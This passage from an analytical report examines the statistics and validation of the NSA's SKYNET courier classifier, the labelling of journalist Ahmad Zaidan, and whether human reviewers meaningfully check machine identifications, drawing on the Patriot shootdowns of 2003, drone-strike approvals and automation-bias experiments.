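The team reported each false alarm rate at the threshold where the classifier missed half the couriers. It also ran the random forest on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the highest scorers were already under surveillance, or "tasked".

| Method | False alarm rate with half the couriers missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Already tasked among the 500 highest scores | Already tasked among the 100 highest |
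|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| The same forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

"Outgoing" presumably refers to features calculated from the calls and messages a phone sent. The extra training examples came from Anchory, a store of NSA intelligence reports. The team searched it for reports by one NSA office that contained the word "courier", collected the selectors in them, and kept only the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

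The improvement over the centroid method is far too large to be luck, because random scoring would put three of seven couriers in the top 0.18 per cent less than once in a million attempts. The forest had learned something that distinguished these couriers' phones from the random ones.

The forest looks worse when judged by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking. The extra examples lowered the false alarm rate but worsened the mean reciprocal rank from 1/9.9 to 1/14. If even one of the seven couriers had ranked first, the average would have been at least 1/7, so none did in either version. On the final slide, the NSA team listed the false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent beside a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10", although the two figures came from different versions of the forest.

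### False alarms across 55 million phones

A false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent across 55 million selectors produces 99,000 false alarms. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported that figure. A rate of 0.008 per cent would produce 4,400.

Precision also depends on how many courier phones there were, and the slides give no estimate. The table below uses two assumed counts, 100 and 1,000 among the 55 million, neither of which is based on evidence.

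| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision if there were 100 courier phones | Precision if there were 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 50 found, 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 500 found, 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 50 found, 1.1% (1 in 89) | 500 found, 10% (1 in 10) |

Even with the better forest and the larger number of couriers, nine out of ten flags would be wrong. With 100 courier phones, most flags would be right only if there were fewer than 50 false alarms in the whole country. That requires a false alarm rate below about 0.00009 per cent, nearly 90 times lower than the best rate the team reported.

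The NSA team looked at the top 500 flags rather than proposing to act on all 4,450. This amounts to using a much higher threshold and probably improved precision. But if there were only 100 courier phones and half of them scored above the lower threshold, the top 500 could contain at most 50, so precision could be no higher than 10 per cent.

A list like this can still be useful. A phone picked at random would have a one in 550,000 chance of belonging to one of 100 couriers, and a flag from the better forest raises the chance to one in 89. Analysts could then apply another check. If it kept 80 per cent of the real couriers on the list but only 1 per cent of the false alarms, 40 couriers and 44 others would remain, and almost half the remaining flags would be correct.

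This works only if the new check relies on different evidence. A second check of travel patterns would pass many of the same people the forest had wrongly flagged. If half the false alarms passed, 40 couriers would remain among 2,240 phones, and precision would be under 2 per cent. The second set of slides proposed several follow-up checks, including ones for frequent handset swapping, repeated travel and contact with suspects. The forest had not used chains of contacts, so checking for contact with suspects added new evidence. But some innocent people have reason both to travel like couriers and to talk to suspects.

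### How little seven couriers can establish

The team must have read the 50 per cent miss rate off a curve, between catching three couriers and catching four, because a classifier cannot miss exactly half of seven. If it caught four, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of couriers it would catch runs from 18 to 90 per cent.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because 0.008 per cent of 100,000 random selectors is only eight phones. The true rate could easily produce anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms nationwide. The test was also too small to measure a rate low enough to make most flags correct. Even one false alarm in 100,000 corresponds to 550 across the country, which is 11 times too many if there were 100 courier phones.

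These ranges assume that the seven were typical couriers, which is doubtful. The NSA knew about them because something had given them away, but a more careful courier might leave his phone at home. The test was also not fully independent if some of the seven pairs belonged to the same man or to people who travelled together, because the training data would still have included a phone with almost the same movements as the one held out.

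The team also used the same seven pairs to compare methods. One chart shows six combinations of classifier and features. Picking the combination that does best on seven examples tends to overstate how well it will do on new examples.

### Ball's criticism of the test

In February 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup published a widely read article in Ars Technica about the slides. Their main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which compiles statistics on human rights abuses. He called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

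Ball's best-known objection, as Nextgov quoted him, was that the assessment was worthless if the analysts had trained and tested the model on the same records. The slides describe holding out each pair in turn, so the analysts did not do this for the couriers. It is therefore wrong to cite Ball as having shown that the NSA tested SKYNET on the same couriers used to train it.

His concern may still apply to the phones of innocent people. The team trained the forest using 100,000 random selectors as examples of ordinary Pakistanis, and measured false alarms on 100,000 selectors. The slides don't make clear whether these were the same phones. If they were, the reported false alarm rate is too low, because untrimmed trees largely memorise their training examples and would seldom misclassify one of those phones as a courier's. The team could easily have avoided the problem by testing on a fresh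 random sample, since it had 55 million selectors to choose from.

Ball told SC Magazine that he thought random forests were a good algorithm, but he considered the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. This broader criticism is stronger than the more famous one because it holds even if the team separated its training and test data perfectly.

### Doubtful labels and tasked phones

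The extra training examples cut the false alarm rate by a factor of more than 20, but nobody had established that the people in them were couriers. A report containing the word "courier" might mention the courier's brother, his employer or a man whom analysts had cleared. The examples were also filtered for "interesting" travel patterns. Because travel is one of the things the classifier measures, the forest was partly learning to reproduce the analysts' idea of how a courier travels.

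How serious this is depends on which couriers the team used to test the enlarged forest. If the team still tested only on the original seven, the new examples did help the forest find them. If the team also counted the added selectors as couriers to be found, part of the improvement was circular. The slides don't make clear which test the team used.

The run on all 55 million selectors seems to avoid these difficulties, because nearly all the phones were absent from the random forest's training data. Of the top 500 selectors, 21 were already tasked, about 33 times as many as expected by chance. The NSA analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". This is their best evidence, but it has three weaknesses.

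A tasked selector is one that interests the agency, but its owner may not be a courier or guilty of anything. The expected figure of 0.64 in 500 implies that the NSA was already monitoring roughly 70,000 of the 55 million selectors. The Intercept reported that the tasked phones visible on the slide belonged to members of Pakistan's intelligence service as well as to people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The slide described one owner only as "Sikh Extremist". The forest may have found people who interested the NSA for many different reasons.

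Some of the 21 may also have been training examples. The number of tasked phones in the top 500 rose from five to 21 when the team added selectors from NSA reports about couriers to the training data. Phones in such reports are likely to be under surveillance, and a forest gives high scores to phones it was trained to label as couriers. Unless the team removed these phones before counting, and the slides do not indicate that it did, some of the increase came from the training examples themselves.

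Random choice was also an easy baseline to beat. People under surveillance in Pakistan probably travelled through Peshawar and the tribal areas more often than the average phone owner, so a simple rule about travel might have done well. The SKYNET slides include no comparison with a simple method of this kind, whereas the EMBERS team tested its protest forecasts against a simple forecast based on past events.

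The other 479 phones in the top 500 were untasked. The team wrote that it had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns", but gave no sign that anyone had identified their owners. The case for the program depends entirely on these untasked phones, because an agency doesn't need an algorithm to find phones it is already monitoring.

### The Al Jazeera bureau chief

Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the slides show the highest score for one that "PROB" (presumably "probably") belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide identified him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera, and gave his number in the government's database of suspected terrorists.

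Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his recorded messages. His work required him to travel to conflict areas and contact militants. The Committee to Protect Journalists said that treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could deter reporters, especially in Pakistan, where they routinely interview militants (CPJ, 2015). In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said he had never hidden his meetings and had published every interview.

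SKYNET probably did not put Zaidan on the watch list. The Intercept inferred from his existing database number that the government had a file on him before the experiment. This makes the slide more troubling as evidence for the method, because the analysts presented his high score as a success and the slides contain nothing to support the earlier designation. If that designation was wrong, the analysts counted a false alarm as a correct result.

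The forest may nevertheless have detected a real similarity between Zaidan and the couriers. A journalist who meets al-Qaeda's leaders may travel on the same roads as their couriers and take similar precautions. His phone could have led the NSA to a courier. In 2010 bin Laden warned his followers that journalists, and Zaidan in particular, might be under surveillance without knowing it. But that would not make Zaidan a courier, and SKYNET was trained on only two classes, couriers and random Pakistanis, with none for reporters who cover militants. A check of contacts, which would help to clear a lorry driver, would only have made Zaidan look more suspicious.

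### From a score to a strike

Besides criticising the statistics, Grothoff and Porup suggested in their article that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. American drone strikes in Pakistan had killed an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 people since 2004, and Privacy International raised the possibility in its summary that most of them had been innocent.

Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the slides did not show whether or how officials used SKYNET's scores to choose targets, as Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts. He was right about the slides, which describe no strike, no nomination for a strike and no threshold at which a phone's owner would become a target. The team also described its results as "preliminary" in June 2012, so this experiment cannot have selected the people who died in the preceding eight years.

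The second set of slides listed "courier machine learning models" as one tool among many, most of them simple rules about travel and phone use. The slides also described a workflow with a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritize travel reports. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory, though he had no inside knowledge.

Robbins's reply does not prove that the scores had no effect on strikes, because a research team had little reason to describe later operations in a presentation about error rates. In 2014 Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said, "we kill people based on metadata", so phone records did contribute to some strikes. A high SKYNET score could have led analysts to watch a man more closely, and officials could have used what the analysts saw when they separately decided whether to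 approve a strike. No public document shows that this happened.

If a score did reach a commander, the law on doubt would apply. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt about the person's status. Until its revision in July 2023, the Pentagon's 2015 manual rejected this presumption and required only a good-faith decision based on the available information. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a middle position, that a commander in doubt must carefully assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. It added that states had hardly addressed the question for wars against armed groups, the category in which Washington placed its conflict with al-Qaeda.

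The choice between the 2015 manual and the protocol makes no difference for a SKYNET score by itself. If only one flag in 89, or even one in ten, is correct, a commander who knows this has no good-faith basis for attacking. The manual left more room for an attack than the protocol did in a closer case, where a score, an informant and drone footage together made it about as likely as not that a man was a courier.

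Even if an identification is correct, Just Security explained, belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. For a civilian, that depends on whether he takes a direct part in the fighting, which a classifier cannot determine by measuring whether his phone use resembles a courier's.

### GCHQ's shortage of labels

The NSA's difficulties were familiar in Britain. GCHQ slides from July 2011 described the same ambition, to discover unknown targets by looking for known patterns of behaviour in all communications events "for country or world" (GCHQ's *Cloud Developers Exchange July 2011* (2015)). That September, the agency completed its data-mining manual for the Heilbronn Institute. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol University working with the surveillance state* (2017) traced the manual's leak to Snowden.

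The manual gives a good reason to try such methods. GCHQ had not known of the bombers who attacked London on 7 July 2005, so it could not have found them by tracing contacts outwards from known suspects. Searches for unusual behaviour had already worked in some cases. People who bought phones only to call one another formed small closed groups that stood out, and calls between payphones had produced valuable leads. Neither search required a learned classifier, because an analyst could describe each pattern in a sentence and a program could look for it by rule.

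GCHQ's manual reported that learning from labelled examples had made "surprisingly little impact" and that few of the agency's research projects had gone into operation, mainly because reliable labels were hard to obtain. People's use of phones and the internet also changed, so any classifier would need regular retraining with fresh labels. Training the NSA's SKYNET once on seven couriers would not have been enough, because couriers also buy new phones and change their habits.

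One of the open problems closely matches the SKYNET experiment. GCHQ had lists of some payphones but no labels for any other phone, and its researchers wanted to know when a classifier could learn from positive examples alone. They had found a mistake in a published solution and were asking mathematicians for a theorem stating the exact conditions under which this was possible. The payphone data had nearly 98,000 labelled examples, while SKYNET had only seven, plus selectors taken from reports, which GCHQ would have called "weak labels".

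The labels were also unlikely to be representative. GCHQ often needed the content of a communication to verify its label, but it usually processed content only for people it already had reason to target, so its verified examples came mainly from them. A classifier trained on these examples may learn what known suspects have in common and miss the people the agency most wants to find, those who have avoided suspicion.

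GCHQ also set an informal standard for usefulness. An analyst might have time to follow up three leads if one was probably of interest, but a list of 300 with five of interest (under 2%) was "not much use". SKYNET's top 500 included 21 tasked phones (about 4%), and its top 100 included six (6%). If those were the only phones of interest, both lists were better than GCHQ's bad example but far short of its good one.

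According to GCHQ, random forests also had the disadvantage that nobody could explain their decisions simply to analysts, who trusted them less as a result. GCHQ wrote that NSA researchers were working on the problem. An analyst who sees only a high score for Zaidan's phone cannot tell whether it reflects his journeys, his calling habits or a quirk in the data. If the program listed the features that raised the score, she might realise that his work as a reporter explained them.

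### Evidence that would settle the question

The NSA could have measured SKYNET's precision by freezing the list of flagged phones and investigating a random sample, including phones it had not selected for surveillance. The investigators should not have known the scores, and some unflagged phones should have been mixed in to show how often they wrongly identified someone as a courier. If they had checked 300 flagged phones and found no courier, precision would almost certainly have been below 1 per cent. They would have needed evidence such as captured documents, reliable informants or the content of messages, because more travel data would only have confirmed that the phone travelled.

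To measure what share of couriers the algorithm missed, analysts could have saved its ranked list, waited until other sources exposed new couriers, and then checked where the list had ranked them. If the algorithm missed about half, they would have needed about 100 newly exposed couriers to estimate that share to within ten percentage points, and there may never have been that many. An agency looking for such rare targets may be unable to know how many it is missing, though it could still measure how often the people it flags are real targets.

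Neither test would show whether the scores contributed to a killing. An investigator would need the records of how officials chose their targets. Zaidan tried to challenge those choices in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly survived five air attacks in Syria. According to the court's opinion in *Zaidan v. Trump*, Zaidan believed that SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist and that the government had therefore put him on a list of people to kill.

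The judge dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing but let some of Kareem's proceed (Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump*) in a ruling on 13 June 2018 (Nuhanovic Foundation's *Zaidan and Kareem et al. v. Donald J. Trump et al*, 2018). The government then invoked the state secrets privilege to withhold information from the court, and in September 2019 the judge ruled against Kareem too (The Desk's *Judge*, 2019). When the court dismissed Zaidan's claims, it was taking the facts from the journalists' complaint and had not tested whether SKYNET's scores were accurate or whether anyone had used them to select a target.

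## Whether a person in the loop really decides

If a SKYNET score ever reached an official who approved drone strikes, the result depended on how closely that official examined it. Every side of the debate in 2015, from Robert Work to the campaigners for meaningful human control, relied on an official in that role.

How much the person's decision matters depends on what they know, how long they have and how often they overrule the machine. Two well-documented cases show how widely the time can vary. In 2003, an American missile crew had about a minute to reject a computer's identification. In 2011 and 2012, the president took an average of 58 days to approve each target for drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia. Neither case is known to have involved machine learning, but in both, people had to judge an identification that another person or a computer had already made.

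### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's mobile air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated in lower airspace crowded with aircraft, where its rules handled ambiguous objects badly.

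The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, the Army trusted the automatic mode far too much after the war.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003. As the aircraft began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly at them on their screen. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic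 signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both airmen died. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes.

The crew had little else to check:

- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
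- Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. A transponder without power might not have answered that query either.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they lacked the wider picture of which aircraft were nearby.

The computer's criteria were also very broad, because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so when the crew queried the aircraft and heard nothing, they were largely repeating a test that the computer had already counted against the aircraft.

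The RAF's Board of Inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing equipment, the transponder, and training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. The two findings are compatible because the crew followed their instructions, which expected them to agree with the computer.

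Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could identify a target without firing at it. Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 under this arrangement. Radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but he either didn't know or forgot that they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire by itself. One launcher fired, and its missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and steered towards the F-18 instead. The Register (2004) reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

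In the F-18 case, nothing fired until the person in the loop gave an order, but he did not know that his order was the decision to fire.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight, though the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight. He had some interest in being proved right, since he had warned the Army in 1992 about over-reliance on Patriot's automatic mode. But the British inquiry supports his main charge, that the Army had taught its crews to trust the system. Hawley counted 11 missile engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. His count leaves out any false identifications that crews rejected in time, so it can't show how often they overruled the computer.

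### Fifty-eight days to approve a target

Officials who approved drone strikes had much more time. In October 2015 The Intercept published parts of a Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 by Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most secretive raids and strikes. A slide from May 2013 set out the approval process:

1. A task force and other intelligence agencies built a case against a person and summarised it on a "baseball card".
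2. The case went to the regional military command, then to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense.
3. The president's senior national security advisers and their deputies examined it.
4. The president approved the target.
5. The military then had 60 days to strike. For the strike itself, the task force needed the agreement of the regional command, the American ambassador and the CIA's station chief in the country. The country's own government was also supposed to agree.

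A single objection was enough to stop a strike. The president took an average of 58 days to sign off, according to The Week's *The 5 biggest takeaways from leaked documents about America's drone war*. With the 60-day window added, a strike could come nearly four months after the president's review began.

The approvers saw a package containing the baseball card and an outline of how the military might reach the target. SIM cards and phone numbers were a key part of the baseball cards, according to Juan González of the news programme Democracy Now! (2015). The Intercept's account mentions no classifier, but a phone flagged by a program such as SKYNET could have entered the process at the first step.

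The president approved each person as a target but did not approve each strike. As Mother Jones (2015) pointed out, he did not know when or where the military would attack, so he could not know the risk to civilians of any particular strike. Lower-ranking officials judged that risk later. According to the study, a strike required a low estimate of civilian harm and near certainty that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing to contradict them.

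Lawfare, a website on national security law, read the documents as evidence of a careful process. It noted that the study was an internal assessment, written from the viewpoint of operators who found the approvals a burden. This is good evidence that the reviews were more than a formality, but weaker evidence that they were accurate, because the study called positive identification a "critical" problem. The task force relied heavily on intercepted communications, many of them from foreign governments with their own interests. If the card listed the wrong man's phone number, a Cabinet member with a month to read it had little chance of noticing.

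The Intercept did not report the number of refusals. Somalia's national security minister knew of no case in which his government had objected, and a former Yemeni official said the Americans had almost never coordinated strikes with President Saleh, who left office in early 2012. Refusal could also create more work. If the 60-day deadline passed, analysts had to build the case again from the beginning, according to a former senior special operations officer. The Intercept added that this could create pressure to shoot before the deadline.

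The Patriot crew needed more time, but the drone approvers could make the same kind of mistake even with plenty of it. A different source of evidence would have helped the approvers more than another week.

### What causes automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a reliable program's advice in favour of their own worse judgement.

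Automation bias arises partly because checking takes effort, so people rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. A good record makes this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a better classifier may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

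Long quiet periods also weaken attention. After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly alert for so long. People who only monitor a system lose practice at the task, so they are slower to notice a problem and take over.

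Operators can also trust a program more than it deserves because their procedures tell them to. Kahn and colleagues argue that the fault then lies with senior commanders, not with the operators' psychology. This explanation fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado at least as well as the usual one, automation bias.

### Experiments on the public, cadets and soldiers

The largest experiment on the subject, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten more rounds, with either seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, and in most rounds they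 then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters said the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

People switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds, so people switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Those with a moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

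This result is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those in which the advice was correct, the cadets accepted wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that the cadets accepted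 it in 8.3 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 18.2 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest the cadets' training as a possible reason, but they did not test it. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the earlier participants. The statistical adjustment for practice scores may not fully account for this difference in skill.

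The cadets seemed no less prone to algorithm aversion than the public. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, against 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are probably far too high. The cadets' 516 trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, including advice that agreed with their first answer. If all those rounds were counted, a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would be recorded as having rejected the advice.

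In the most realistic of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. There was no sign of automation bias. Shereshevsky warned in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this was a single study with clear limitations.

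It is still strong evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. An experiment by the Australian Army Research Centre likewise suggested that people in a combat simulation may give an AI tool's data no weight. But soldiers who are reluctant to trust a machine are not necessarily good at spotting its mistakes. A soldier who approves fewer AI recommendations may be rejecting good and bad ones alike.

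The aircraft experiments also left out several conditions that encourage automation bias. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of targets sees the machine's answer first. The cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes, too short for boredom or a long run of correct advice to make them careless. Because every adviser offered an answer, the experiments could not detect errors of omission, which may be the more serious kind for an analyst whose software has already discarded most of the material.

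### A thousand nominations

Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. The table compares three reviewers. The first catches 90 per cent of the errors and the second catches 30 per cent, and neither rejects a correct nomination. The third rejects 30 per cent of the list at random.

| Reviewer | Nominations rejected | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
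|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 90 | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 30 | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
| Rejects 30% at random | 300 | 70 | 700 | 10% |

The careful reviewer overrules the machine only 9 per cent of the time, while the random reviewer does so 30 per cent of the time and approves a list no more accurate than it would have been without review. A high rate of overruling is therefore poor evidence of good judgement, and a low rate may mean either that the machine is accurate or that the reviewer is not checking.

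A natural response to the reviewer who catches 30 per cent is to add a second. The number of wrong targets that get past both is:

wrong targets approved = 100 × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

Here c₁ is the share of errors the first reviewer catches, and c₂ is the share of the remaining errors the second catches. If the second reviewer also catches 30 per cent of the errors the first missed, 49 wrong targets remain. But c₂ is likely to be much lower if both reviewers read the same file.

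Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from bad data, such as a phone number attached to the wrong man, and 40 from the program misreading good data. Rereading the file can't reveal the first kind. The first reviewer catches three-quarters of the second kind, or 30, which leaves 70 errors. An equally skilled colleague with the same file catches three-quarters of the ten remaining misreadings, or seven or eight, so about 62 wrong targets get through. Even a perfect second reviewer would leave 60. A check that used other evidence, such as an informant who has met the man, would leave 49 even if it caught only 30 per cent of the 70.

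In both the Tornado case and the drone approvals, people rechecked the same evidence. The crew in the Tornado case checked for a signal whose absence the computer had already counted, and the drone approvers passed one baseball card up through several levels. Requiring two forms of intelligence was a sensible attempt to avoid this problem, but it works only if the two are independent. If operators use an intercepted phone signal to aim a drone's camera, the video may confirm that a man is there without confirming who he is.

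Even a careful reviewer can let many wrong targets through when a system nominates thousands. Shereshevsky contrasted a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If a tenth of the AI system's nominations were wrong and the reviewer caught 90 per cent of the errors, more than 180 wrong targets would still get through each year, which is more than the total number the human-led process finds. Shereshevsky's own concern was with lawful targets. Armies have always left many of these alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. A reviewer may judge each nomination correctly and still never be asked whether the army should attack so many targets.

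### Errors people make without machines

Supporters of automation reply that people make deadly mistakes without it too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The passengers would have survived if the crew had relied more on the system.

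Research by the law professor Gregory McNeal, cited by The Intercept, found that misidentification accounted for 70 per cent of the cases in which American strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan caused collateral damage. In January 2015 a CIA drone strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, although officials had watched the site almost continuously and were nearly certain that the hostages were not there.

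These cases show that human judgement is far from perfect, but not that adding a machine reduces errors. McNeal's figure is a share of the strikes that harmed civilians, so it isn't an error rate for all strikes. The people who made those identifications also already relied on cameras and intercepted signals. A fair comparison would give the same cases to people alone, to a program alone and to people with the program, and count wrong approvals and wrong rejections for each. None of the experiments above did this for real targets, and there appears to be no published figure for how often reviewers overrule a targeting system in the field.

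Hawley did not want to abolish automation either. He wrote that operators who insisted on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed in a mass attack by ballistic missiles. The reply is therefore strongest for missile defence, where a crew may be unable to defend itself without automation. A planned strike on one man allows time to look for other evidence, so there is less reason to accept the machine's output without checking it.

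### What might help a reviewer refuse

Training is the most common proposal. The West Point results are encouraging, but the Army's experience with Patriot is less so. After 2003 the Army added cases like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's identifications. It did not lengthen the training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He wanted crews to practise on difficult cases instead of routine drills, and to learn from experience when to trust the system.

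Another proposal is to display the machine's uncertainty. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Trained people seem to pay attention to such labels, but the label did not predict whether the advice was right, so the experiment can't show that the label improved their decisions. A program that displays high confidence in a wrong target could lead to worse decisions.

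Explanations have the same weakness, because one drawn from the same faulty data would not reveal that the phone belonged to someone else. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between the soldiers' willingness to act on AI and on human intelligence, which is an improvement if the recommendation is correct. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they make users verify the output themselves.

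Independent sources address that problem directly, though nobody seems to have measured their effect in real targeting. The best evidence comes from the Tornado inquiry, where the Ministry of Defence reported that the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had seen the wider air picture. Its investigators also recommended closer coordination over the use of airspace, and the head of RAF Strike Command added a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off. That check could have revealed that the transponder wasn't working hours before any missile crew had to interpret the lack of a reply.

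Reviewers also need time to refuse and a safe way to do it. In the Tornado case, a short delay would probably have been enough. The standby arrangement before the loss of the F-18 was also a delay, but it failed because the officer did not understand what would end the standby. After that accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. No more missiles came in that war, so the restriction did no harm.

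For planned strikes, a delay does much less harm. Reviewers can say no more easily if an approval can lapse without penalty than if a lapse forces analysts to start again. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled military decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. An agency that disagrees could run exercises at the speed and volume of real operations, include nominations it knows to be wrong, and count how many its reviewers reject.

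## Whether a learning system can be tested before it is used

An exercise with planted errors shows how well reviewers catch a program's mistakes. An agency also needs to know how many mistakes the program will make, preferably before anyone relies on it. Lawyers need the same evidence for a weapons review.

### How testers approve an ordinary weapon

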